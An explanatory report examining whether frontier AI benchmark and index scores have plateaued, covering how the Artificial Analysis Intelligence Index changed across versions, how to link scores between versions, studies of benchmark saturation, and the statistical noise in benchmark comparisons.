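# Whether frontier AI benchmark scores have plateaued, and the turn to efficiency and deployment

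## What an intelligence index measures and what a plateau could mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. The leading ones can write software, answer research questions and do office work. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models and release new versions every few months. People mostly use tests to compare a new version with the old one or with a competitor's. Several organisations combine the results of many tests into one number per model, which buyers, investors and journalists watch. When the top number stalls or falls, some of them conclude that AI has levelled off and that the companies now compete on price and convenience. Whether that follows depends on how the number works and what "levelled off" means.

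### Some vocabulary

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Companies usually charge customers by the token.

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, adjusting the parameters along the way, and then refines the model with further examples and feedback. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce an output from an input. Some developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Others keep the parameters private and sell access.

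A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can lose that status without getting worse.

Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text the model may generate before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, lists six levels, from "none" to "xhigh", though not every model supports all of them. The reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, and OpenAI bills for it at the same rate as for the answer. So the same model has different scores and costs at different settings, and if two models are tested at different settings, any difference between their results may be due mostly to the settings.

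A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

### Many tests, one number

An aggregate index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Probably the most quoted is the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In the version current since November 2026, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out, the index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category carries a quarter of the weight. As a formula,

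index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉,

where each s is a benchmark score between 0 and 100 and the weights w add up to 1. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, asks a model to change the code of real open-source projects, and it has a weight of 15%. A model that gains ten points there gains one and a half points on the index. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks that the model carries out by typing commands to a computer, also has a weight of 15%. A new model that is 20 points better on the first and 20 points worse on the second lands exactly where its predecessor did, although it is a rather different model.

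AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, produces an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Elo ratings, also used in chess, come from head-to-head comparisons and have no upper limit. To include the rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort is fixed at 1,000, which converts to 0.25. Models rated 2,500 and 3,000 would therefore both get the maximum score of 1. Artificial Analysis says it may reset the conversion as models advance so that scores continue to distinguish between them.

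Artificial Analysis presents the index as a combined measure for comparing models and says it may not suit every use. The index mainly tests models on English text. Its make-up changes between versions, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. For changes over time, the company has a separate Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as a statistical estimate of general capability.

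The research group Epoch AI publishes the other main number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It too is a statistical estimate, built from many benchmarks, and it has no maximum. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### The claim that competition has moved elsewhere

The idea that AI companies no longer compete mainly on capability has a respectable source in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). (The "AI Index" is a report, not a score.) The overview of its technical performance chapter describes capability as "no longer a clear differentiator", with competitive pressure moving toward cost, reliability and real-world usefulness. The main evidence is the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by human votes. In March 2026, the best models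 from four companies were within 25 points of one another on it.

Despite what sounds like a plateau, the first of the report's top takeaways is that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. Stanford HAI cites, among other evidence, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the best result rose from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in one year. A few pages earlier, the report's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, call the leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another".

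There is no contradiction here, because rival models can score close together while all of them improve. "No longer a differentiator" describes the differences between models at one moment, not whether their scores are rising over time. The two are easy to confuse because "plateau" can refer to either one, as well as to a third claim.

### Three meanings of "plateau"

By a plateau, most people seem to mean that the ability of the best model stops rising. This could happen. Bengio and colleagues include progress that levels off near current capabilities among their plausible scenarios for 2030, along with slower progress, steady progress and dramatic acceleration.

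Stanford HAI asserted convergence, which means that the top models become more alike in ability, so a buyer gives up little by choosing one over another.

Sufficiency is the claim that further gains stop mattering to most users because the models they already have do the job. The press has mostly written about this kind of plateau. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore*, reported that customers' spending on Anthropic's flagship model was plateauing as cheaper models proved good enough. The headline of The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* makes much the same point.

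Each of these can be true while the other two are false. The scores in the table are invented, and the scale has no maximum, so a ceiling can't limit them. Labs A and B each have a best model. The "needed" column gives the score above which most users would notice no further improvement.

| Invented case | Lab A, year 1 → year 2 | Lab B, year 1 → year 2 | Gap between labs | Needed by most users |
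|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall only | 60 → 60 | 40 → 40 | 20 → 20 | 80 |
| Convergence only | 60 → 70 | 40 → 69 | 20 → 1 | 80 |
| Sufficiency only | 60 → 80 | 40 → 60 | 20 → 20 | 35 |

In the stall case, neither lab makes progress, Lab A keeps its lead, and users still want something better. In the convergence case, the best model improves by ten points, but Lab B has nearly caught up, and a customer might reasonably choose between them on price. In the sufficiency case, progress is fast and Lab A keeps its lead, but most customers already had what they needed.

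In practice the three probably affect one another. A stall by the leader tends to bring convergence, because the followers have time to catch up. Convergence is much weaker evidence of a stall, since a gap also closes when followers speed up, as Lab B does in the table. And if most customers are satisfied, a lab has less commercial reason to pay for the next jump in ability, though it may have other reasons.

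The "needed" column is the least realistic part of the table, because users have different thresholds and those thresholds change. Someone who found last year's model good enough for drafting emails may this year want to hand over a week's work. So evidence that a model is sufficient for today's uses doesn't settle much about uses that nobody has tried yet. Averages can also mislead. The headline claim in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) is that mid-tier models offer 90% of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost. This is a very good deal for a customer whose work lies within that 90%. But models of different strength mostly differ on hard tasks, so a customer with hard tasks may need the capability that the mid-tier model lacks.

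Which meaning of a plateau matters depends on what someone needs to decide. A company choosing a supplier can act on convergence or sufficiency, and whether the best models are still improving makes little difference to it. Anyone forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2030, or how dangerous it might become, needs to know whether progress has stalled, and learns little from most customers having switched to cheaper models.

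### Why a score out of 100 has to flatten

Suppose a benchmark has a maximum score of 100, and the best model scores 50. The top score can rise by at most 50 more points. If it never falls, its yearly gains must eventually shrink toward zero, regardless of how models' abilities change.

A formula shows how early the effect sets in. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of a model on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, as

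score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α sets how sharply the score responds to the difference between them. The score is 50% when C equals D. The score plotted against capability is an S-shaped curve, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top.

If α is 1 and a model's capability starts equal to the benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year, its score starts at 50 and reaches 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99 over the next five years. The score rises 23 points in the first year and one point in the last, though the model improved by the same amount in both. Someone looking only at the scores would see rapid progress slowing almost to a stop.

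Near the top of a benchmark's scale, a real stall and steady progress would both produce a flat line, so a flat line isn't evidence of either. People in the field call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the top, that it no longer separates them. Saturation also makes convergence hard to judge, because two models of quite different ability can score 98 and 99.

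Scores at the bottom of the curve are just as uninformative. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

If top scores flatten in the middle of the range, say at 45 for a year, the maximum of 100 can't be the reason, and a stall on that kind of task becomes a serious explanation. But a benchmark's design can still limit scores well below 100. As Ho and colleagues note, errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, the real ceiling is around 90, and nobody may know it. Averaging can also hide a limit. If an index puts half its weight on benchmarks where the best model scores 98 and half on benchmarks where it scores 30, the index is 64, but half of it has almost no room to rise.

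Ability has no natural unit, so a claim that its rise has slowed depends on the choice of scale. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another can turn a slowdown into a speedup without changing the order of the models. No such change can turn a plateau into a rise, so a claim that ability has stopped rising does not have this problem. Treating ability as one quantity is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and progress could stop in one kind of work while continuing in another.

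The evidence on the three claims starts with the published index scores, taken version by version, followed by studies of how benchmarks saturate. Statistical scales make models from different years comparable, and some measures, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, have no maximum score. Public and private tests compare rivals directly. The case for a turn to efficiency rests on other evidence: the cost of reaching a given score, experiments with smaller models and with designs that use only part of a network at a time, work on handling long texts more efficiently, and records of company spending, product releases and customer use.

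## Published index scores, version by version

The best model on the Intelligence Index scored 73 in late 2025 and 65 in November 2026. Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests several times between those dates, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that models got worse. None of the nine tests in use today was part of the index in the same form a year earlier. Interpreting these scores mostly means separating changes in the models from changes in the tests.

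### What goes into the number today

The table below breaks down the current version, 5.0.1, by test and shows the best score on each test when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis gives models one attempt per task on the larger tests and three or five on most of the smaller ones, then averages the attempts, so a lucky run on a 40-question test counts for less.

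| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks × attempts | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% | 91 × 1 | Rating of 1,812 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (office workflows across simulated apps) | 5% | 657 × 1 | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions on long professional documents) | 5% | 100 × 5 | 33% (Muse Wonder Full) |
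| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source projects) | 15% | 132 × 3 | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical jobs on a command line) | 10% | 66 × 3 | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | 70 × 3 | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | 40 × 5 | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual recall) | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | 48 on its own scale (Claude Opus 5.5) |
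| General | HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Two of these scores, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, are not percentages. Sonnet 5.5's AA-Briefcase rating converts to 0.656, which contributes 9.8 of the 15 available points. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so models added later don't change it. For AA-Omniscience, the share of correct answers counts for 10% of the index, and a measure of how well the model avoids making things up counts for 5%. The index doesn't use the benchmark's own scale, which runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts points for wrong answers.

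Six models hold the top scores on the nine tests. A hypothetical model that matched the best score on every test except AA-Omniscience would earn about 52 of the 85 points those eight tests carry. So if top scores in version 5 stall soon, the index's maximum of 100 will not be a good explanation.

### How the tests changed

Artificial Analysis dates version 1 to January 2024 and version 2 to February 2025. Its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* lists the tests used in early 2025, which were much like exams: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), LiveCodeBench and SciCode (programming), and AIME and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Two updates on consecutive days in August 2025 removed MATH-500 and the 2024 edition of AIME, and added AIME 2025, IFBench (following instructions) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents).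 Version 3, in September 2025, added the first tests that require a model to carry out a job in many steps: Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates customer support.

Version 4.0, in January 2026, removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which the leading models had largely mastered. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.2 at 96.9% on AIME 2025. The new version replaced them with AA-Omniscience, CritPt and GDPval-AA, which tests models on producing the kinds of documents and spreadsheets that people in 44 occupations produce. GPT-5.2 had the highest CritPt score, at 11.6%.

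In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, with harder editions of the command-line and customer-support tests. It dropped IFBench because the test no longer separated frontier models well enough. Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* (2026) lists Fable 5, the overall leader at the time, at 63.5% on IFBench, against 98.5% on τ²-Bench Telecom. Either the leading models had clustered well below 100%, or the strongest model overall was not especially good at this test. In both cases, a test can be called "saturated" even when the overall leader is far from full marks.

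Updates then became more frequent. Artificial Analysis (2026) had held back changes to keep the index stable through a run of model launches, but decided in September that the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. The company's front page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, dates the two updates to 4 and 7 September. Version 5.0, released in October, removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions. A patch in November regraded CritPt.

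### The top scores as published

| Date | Version | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3.0 | – | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| 9 June | 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 65 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 24 July | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 1 September | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| 7 September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
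| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

The January score comes from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, though other coverage of the launch gives GPT-5.2 a score of 51. The last score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Without the version column, a plot of these ten scores would show them moving between 50 and 73 over a year, with no upward trend.

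Something is wrong with that reading. A record can't fall while the tests and scoring stay fixed, because the earlier model keeps its score when a weaker one comes out. Yet the series falls three times, from 73 to 50, from 65 to 60 and from 66 to 53, and each fall coincides with a new version of the index. Otherwise, the top score can drop only if a model leaves the market. This nearly mattered in June, when Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable and the best model customers could use, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56.

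This wandering is roughly what we should expect from a well-maintained index. When the leading models get too good at a test, Artificial Analysis replaces it with a harder one, and the top score drops. VentureBeat describes the fall from 73 to 50 as a recalibration to restore room for improvement. If Artificial Analysis keeps doing this, top scores will stay somewhere in the middle of the scale whether models improve slowly or quickly, but faster improvement would require more frequent changes to the index. Version 4.0 lasted five months and version 4.3, counting its patches, about seven weeks. The shorter interval is weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can also update its product for commercial reasons.

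### The arithmetic of replacing a test

Suppose a test with a weight w leaves the index and another takes over the same weight. For any one model,

change in index = w × (score on new test − score on old test).

If a model scores 95 on the old test and 12 on the new one, and the test's weight is 10%, its index score falls by 0.10 × (95 − 12) = 8.3 points even though the model hasn't changed.

Those numbers are plausible, judging by Gemini 3 Pro Preview's results in January 2026. If every test counts for a tenth of the index, for simplicity, replacing AIME 2025, where the model scored 96.7, with CritPt, where it scored 9.1, lowers its index score by 8.8 points. Replacing MMLU-Pro with AA-Omniscience lowers it by another 5.7, because the model answered 54% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly but scored only 12% for avoiding made-up answers, and the two parts had equal weight. The two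 replacements together lower its score by 14.5 points, well over half of the 23-point fall in the top score that month.

A swap also changes how the index responds to later progress. A model that scores 95 on a test with a 10% weight can add at most half a point to its index score by improving on that test. If it scores 12 on a replacement with the same weight, it can add up to 8.8 points. The swap therefore lowers the model's index score, but the same improvement in the model may afterwards raise that score much more.

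Changing the weights has similar effects even when the tests stay the same. Between versions 4.1 and 4.2, CritPt rose from 6% to 10% of the index, and GDPval-AA fell from 20% to 10%. That shifts points from models that are good at producing office documents to those that are good at physics.

### Linking one version to the next

Artificial Analysis scored some models under two or more versions of its index. Those models didn't change, so any difference between a model's scores comes from the index, apart from measurement noise. These models can therefore be used to relate scores from one version to the next.

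| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 60 | 55 | | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 60 | 62 | 50 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 61 | 63 | 51 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 59 | 61 | 47 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 66 | 53 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | 53 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | | | | 44 | 32 |

Scores can be compared reliably across the first version change. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. A week later, under version 4.1 of the index, both models scored about five points lower. The fall in the top score from 65 to 60 therefore came entirely from the change in tests.

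Even a patch to the index can change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI models that grade some of the answers and reported that most models moved by less than a point. But Opus 5 went from 61 in July to 63 in August because of the new graders, and the other leaders in the table also gained about two points.

September's changes were much larger. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 66, the highest score it had measured. On September 7, two index versions later, it scored the same model at 53. The other three models scored in both versions lost 12, 12 and 14 points. Because the four drops are so similar, they provide a fairly good basis for comparing scores across the two versions.

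With the versions connected, it is possible to ignore the jumps between them and add up only the gains within them:

- Under version 4.0, the top score rose from 50 to 65, a gain of 15.
- Under version 4.1, it rose from 60 to 61, a gain of 1.
- Under version 4.1.1, it rose from 63 to 66, a gain of 3.
- At the launch of version 4.3, the new GPT-6 Astra only tied with Fable 5.1, so there was no gain.
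- Under version 5, Astra's 57 is the best score of any earlier model in the table, and Fable 5.2 reached 65, a gain of 8.

The total gain between January and November 2026 is 27 points. A naive comparison of January's 50 with November's 65 shows a rise of only 15, and one that starts from 73 shows a drop of 8. The one-point gain in July could easily be noise. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis puts the index's margin of error at just under one point either way, and Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) treats the new model and Fable 5 as effectively tied. The gains of 15 and 8 points are far too large to be noise. The November patch can't account for much of the 8-point gain, since it regraded a test with a 10% weight, and a ten-point change on that test would move the index by only one point.

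### How far to trust the linked series

The linked total is reasonable evidence of the direction of change but poor evidence of its size, because it treats a point in one version as equal to a point in another, and they aren't equal. Adding 27 to the late 2025 score of 73 gives 100, a perfect score on version 3, but this doesn't mean Fable 5.2 would get every question in version 3 right.

The clearest sign of this is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis scored it 44 under version 4.3, nine points behind GPT-6 Astra, and 32 under version 5, 25 points behind, though neither model had changed. If version 5 stretches every gap as much as this one, the 8-point gain under version 5 would have been about 3 points under version 4.3, and the linked total would be 22. That total is probably too low for models near the top, but there are too few overlapping scores to tell.

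Rankings can also change between versions. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 under version 4.3. Astra then rose to 57, while a release page from Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1's best setting at 50. The page doesn't list a version, but its costs match those of version 5. Starting the last step from Fable 5.1 would make the final gain 15 points and the total 34. No single number can convert one version's scores into the other's, because two models that tied under version 4.3 ended up seven points apart.

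Comparison is also harder because so few models appear on both sides of a version change. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because version 5 covered only the newest models, so a chart could no longer go back to 2023. The newsletter datamager points to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which changes its questions every year and still produces comparable scores. However, the SAT's makers aim to keep each edition about as hard as the last, whereas Artificial Analysis deliberately makes its index harder.

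Gains within a version may also overstate progress, because developers can tune a model to a published test or accidentally train it on the answers, raising its score more than its ability. Artificial Analysis has responded by relying more on tests with private questions or answers, which carried 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0. Some inflation is plausible in the 15-point gain under version 4.0, when the index relied mostly on public tests. The gain under version 5 is harder to attribute to these problems.

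The other doubt is that some scores understate what the developer has built. Anthropic's safeguards send certain requests to an older model, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. Fable 5's score of 65 therefore combines the results of two models. It is the right figure for customers, who get the same combination, but it may underestimate the stronger model's ability.

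### Tests chosen because they are hard

CritPt went from nearly impossible to partly too easy in under ten months. In January the best model solved 11.6% of its 71 problems. By October its creators had revised it into 70 problems, and seven frontier models had each solved the same 30 in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis now scores models only on the other 40, and GPT-6 Astra still scored 72%. Most of this rise very likely comes from better models, though some of it comes from changes to the problems and from letting models run code while they work.

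Leaving out the easy problems is justified because a problem that every leading model always solves adds the same amount to all their scores and doesn't help anyone choose between them. But it also makes the score harder to interpret. If Astra solved the 30 omitted problems every time, its score on all 70 would be (30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70, or 84%. On the same assumption, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score would rise from 45% to 69%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 27 points to 15.

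So a score of 45% on the subset means that a model fails more than half the time on problems that at least one of seven very strong models got wrong at least once, not on research-level physics problems of this kind in general. This selection hurts weaker models most. A model that could solve 20 of the easier 30 problems and none of the others would get 29% on the full test and zero on the subset. Such selection is probably one reason open-weight models fell so far behind in version 5. The effect is sometimes smaller. When Artificial Analysis filtered saturated questions out of AA-Omniscience, scores on that test's own scale fell by only two points on average.

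Strict scoring can lower scores much as hard questions do. In September, Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA with partial credit for each objective it completed, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the workflows. GDP.pdf gives no partial credit, and an answer has to meet about 13 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 34% of the tasks (0.92^13 ≈ 0.34). The best model at the launch of version 5 passed 33%.

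## Statistical studies of benchmark saturation

Artificial Analysis repeatedly retired tests because they had become too easy for the leading models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how common this is. It rated saturation as high or very high on 29 of them, including 14 rated very high, because the five best models' scores were so close together. However, the count depends a lot on how the paper measured saturation, and its evidence on the causes is weaker than its abstract suggests.

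### A formula for saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark "saturated" if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest the benchmark allows. They call it "stagnated" if the top models are indistinguishable but score lower than that. Of the two, only stagnation could be evidence that the models themselves have stopped improving.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in the scores. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions of full marks, and n is the number of questions, then

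noise = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two models tie, and it falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Values of at least 0.7 count as high, and values of at least 0.9 count as very high. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The noise is 3.4 points, so R, the gap divided by the noise, is 1.0/3.4, or about 0.30, and the index is 0.92.

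Akhtar and colleagues' formula for sampling noise is unusual because it divides by √n instead of n. They chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the usual formula the largest would have had almost no noise and would rarely have counted as saturated. Their formula treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as if there were only 22. With the usual formula, the noise for MATH-500 is 0.7 points and its index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which is in the "low" category. LiveCodeBench's index drops from a high 0.77 to almost zero.

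The researchers tested how much this choice mattered by switching to the usual formula. The benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five categories. The study is therefore decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but its estimate that the share is about half is weakly supported.

The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation. Some of the 29 may therefore be benchmarks on which models have stalled below the maximum possible score. Closely grouped scores at one date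 can't establish that, however, since all five models might have better successors a few months later.

### What predicts saturation, and how weakly

Most of the 60 benchmarks came from 61 reports by major AI developers, and the rest came from highly cited papers and targeted searches. Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks, and the analysis used 14 properties related to saturation, including age, size, language, question format and known errors.

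Age had one of the clearest associations with saturation, though a weak one. Saturation was high or very high for 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. With about 20 benchmarks per age group on average, the difference comes to two or three benchmarks. In a regression that combined the properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but it had so many explanatory variables for only 60 data points that some of that is probably overfitting.

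Larger tests were less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest them as one remedy. The advice is sound, but the finding follows partly from the formula, because more questions reduce the noise and so lower the index. If two models' scores on a 100-question test differ by half the noise, the index is 0.78. If the models get the same two scores on a 10,000-question test, the index is 0.08.

Public benchmarks were no more saturated than those with private test data, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private data. Even if keeping test questions private halved the rate of saturation, a sample of four would rarely reveal it.

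In the abstract, the researchers also credit expert curation with making benchmarks last longer. Benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation at comparable ages, but the groups differed in age, and the researchers say that age remains a confounder. One of their examples of a durable expert-made benchmark, the ARC-AGI puzzles, has since come much closer to saturation. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the yearly contest on the second edition, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

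Most of the other suspected causes had no clear effect on saturation. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more resistant than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free-form answers. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also much older, so people had had more time to find their faults.

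These findings come from a single snapshot of benchmarks of different ages, so they can't show that ageing itself causes saturation. Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that developers repeatedly optimise their models for the same tests, which would mean that high scores exaggerate ability. But an old benchmark may also be saturated because people designed it for much weaker models, in which case high scores reflect real progress. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same benchmarks for years and comparing them with new tests of the same skills. The study may also understate the effect of age, because it needed reasonably current leaderboards and so probably missed benchmarks that developers had abandoned because they were saturated.

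### Measuring a model against two tests at once

When a leaderboard no longer separates models, a second test may still do so. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores for 34 models from 10 companies, released between June 2024 and March 2026, on two tests: SWE-bench Verified for coding and GPQA Diamond for science. Most of the scores came from the companies themselves. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other (the correlation is 0.72), and the best-fitting line is

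GPQA Diamond = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified + 46.4.

Amin proposes tracking how far each model lies from this line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on coding, which predicts 87.8% on science, but it actually scored 91.3%, about 3.5 points above the line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6% on coding and only 74.1% on science, 13.1 points below the line. A coding leaderboard would show the two as nearly tied. Amin interprets releases above the line as emphasising reasoning and those below it as emphasising coding.

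The second proposal is to switch to a newer test when the top five models' spread on the old test, divided by their spread on the newer one, is below 0.2. Amin gives spreads of 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.1 on GPQA Diamond, for a ratio of 0.14. Amin's list of scores also has Sonnet 4.6 within that 1.3-point band, and including it would widen the GPQA Diamond spread to 20 points and strengthen the case for switching.

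The rule is useful, but a model's distance from the line is hard to interpret. Running GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning effort, with no change to the model, moved it 7.8 points relative to the line. The typical deviation in the whole sample is about the same, 8.2 points, so some of what looks like a company's priorities may be the setting it chose for its published scores. Amin reports that five later models all fell within the line's 95% prediction range, but that range extends 16 points in each direction. Claude Opus 4.7 had a predicted score of 91.3%, so any score from about 75% to 100% would have counted as a successful prediction. Amin also describes the pattern as a series of phase transitions, by analogy with physics, but the evidence for the latest transition comes from four models.

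The measure's main limitation for judging whether scores have plateaued is that it compares models with one another. If every company's next model improved along the line, all the distances would stay the same.

### How big a gap has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

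This is roughly how far the score would typically be from the model's score on an endless supply of similar questions.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. At a score of 94%, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 198), or 1.7 points. The difference between two models scoring near that level has a standard error √2 times as large, 2.4 points, and the usual 95% threshold is 1.96 times that. Two models therefore need to differ by nearly 5 points, or about nine questions, before the difference is statistically significant. A test of 70 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench-Science, is much noisier. At a score of 60%, its standard error is almost 6 points, and two models need to differ by about 16 points. An index that averages nine tests is steadier because errors on different tests partly cancel out.

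Running each task several times removes only part of the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Suppose a model always solves 35 of the 70 tasks, never solves 21, and solves the remaining 14 half the time. Its average is 60%. Repeats reduce only the luck from run to run, which affects just those 14 tasks. The standard error is 5.9 points with one attempt per task and 5.4 with three. With unlimited attempts it would still be 5.2, because a different set of 70 tasks might contain more or fewer that the model can solve. One attempt at each of 280 different tasks would reduce it to 2.9.

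The noise from having only 70 tasks matters if the score is meant to represent the kind of work they are drawn from, but someone who only wants to know which model is better at these 70 tasks can ignore it.

These thresholds also treat the two models' errors as unrelated, which is too pessimistic when both models answer the same questions. Suppose the stronger model correctly answers every question the weaker one does, plus six more out of 198, a gap of only 3 points. If the models were equally good, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all six disagreements favored the same model, which is below the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Checking this requires results for individual questions, but leaderboards mostly publish totals.

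*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why a score stops rising

If the top score on a benchmark has been stuck at 85% for a year and noise isn't the explanation, models may have stopped getting better at this kind of task. It's also possible that errors in the official answers are holding scores down, or that a few tasks are impossible because the grader checks for something the instructions leave out.

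Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is more confusing because it raises scores. It can still lead to a stall, since leaked answers stop producing gains once every developer's training data contains them. It can also hide flawed tasks that would otherwise cap scores, by letting models pass tasks that nobody could solve from the instructions alone. The total score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so identifying them requires examining the tasks that models still fail.

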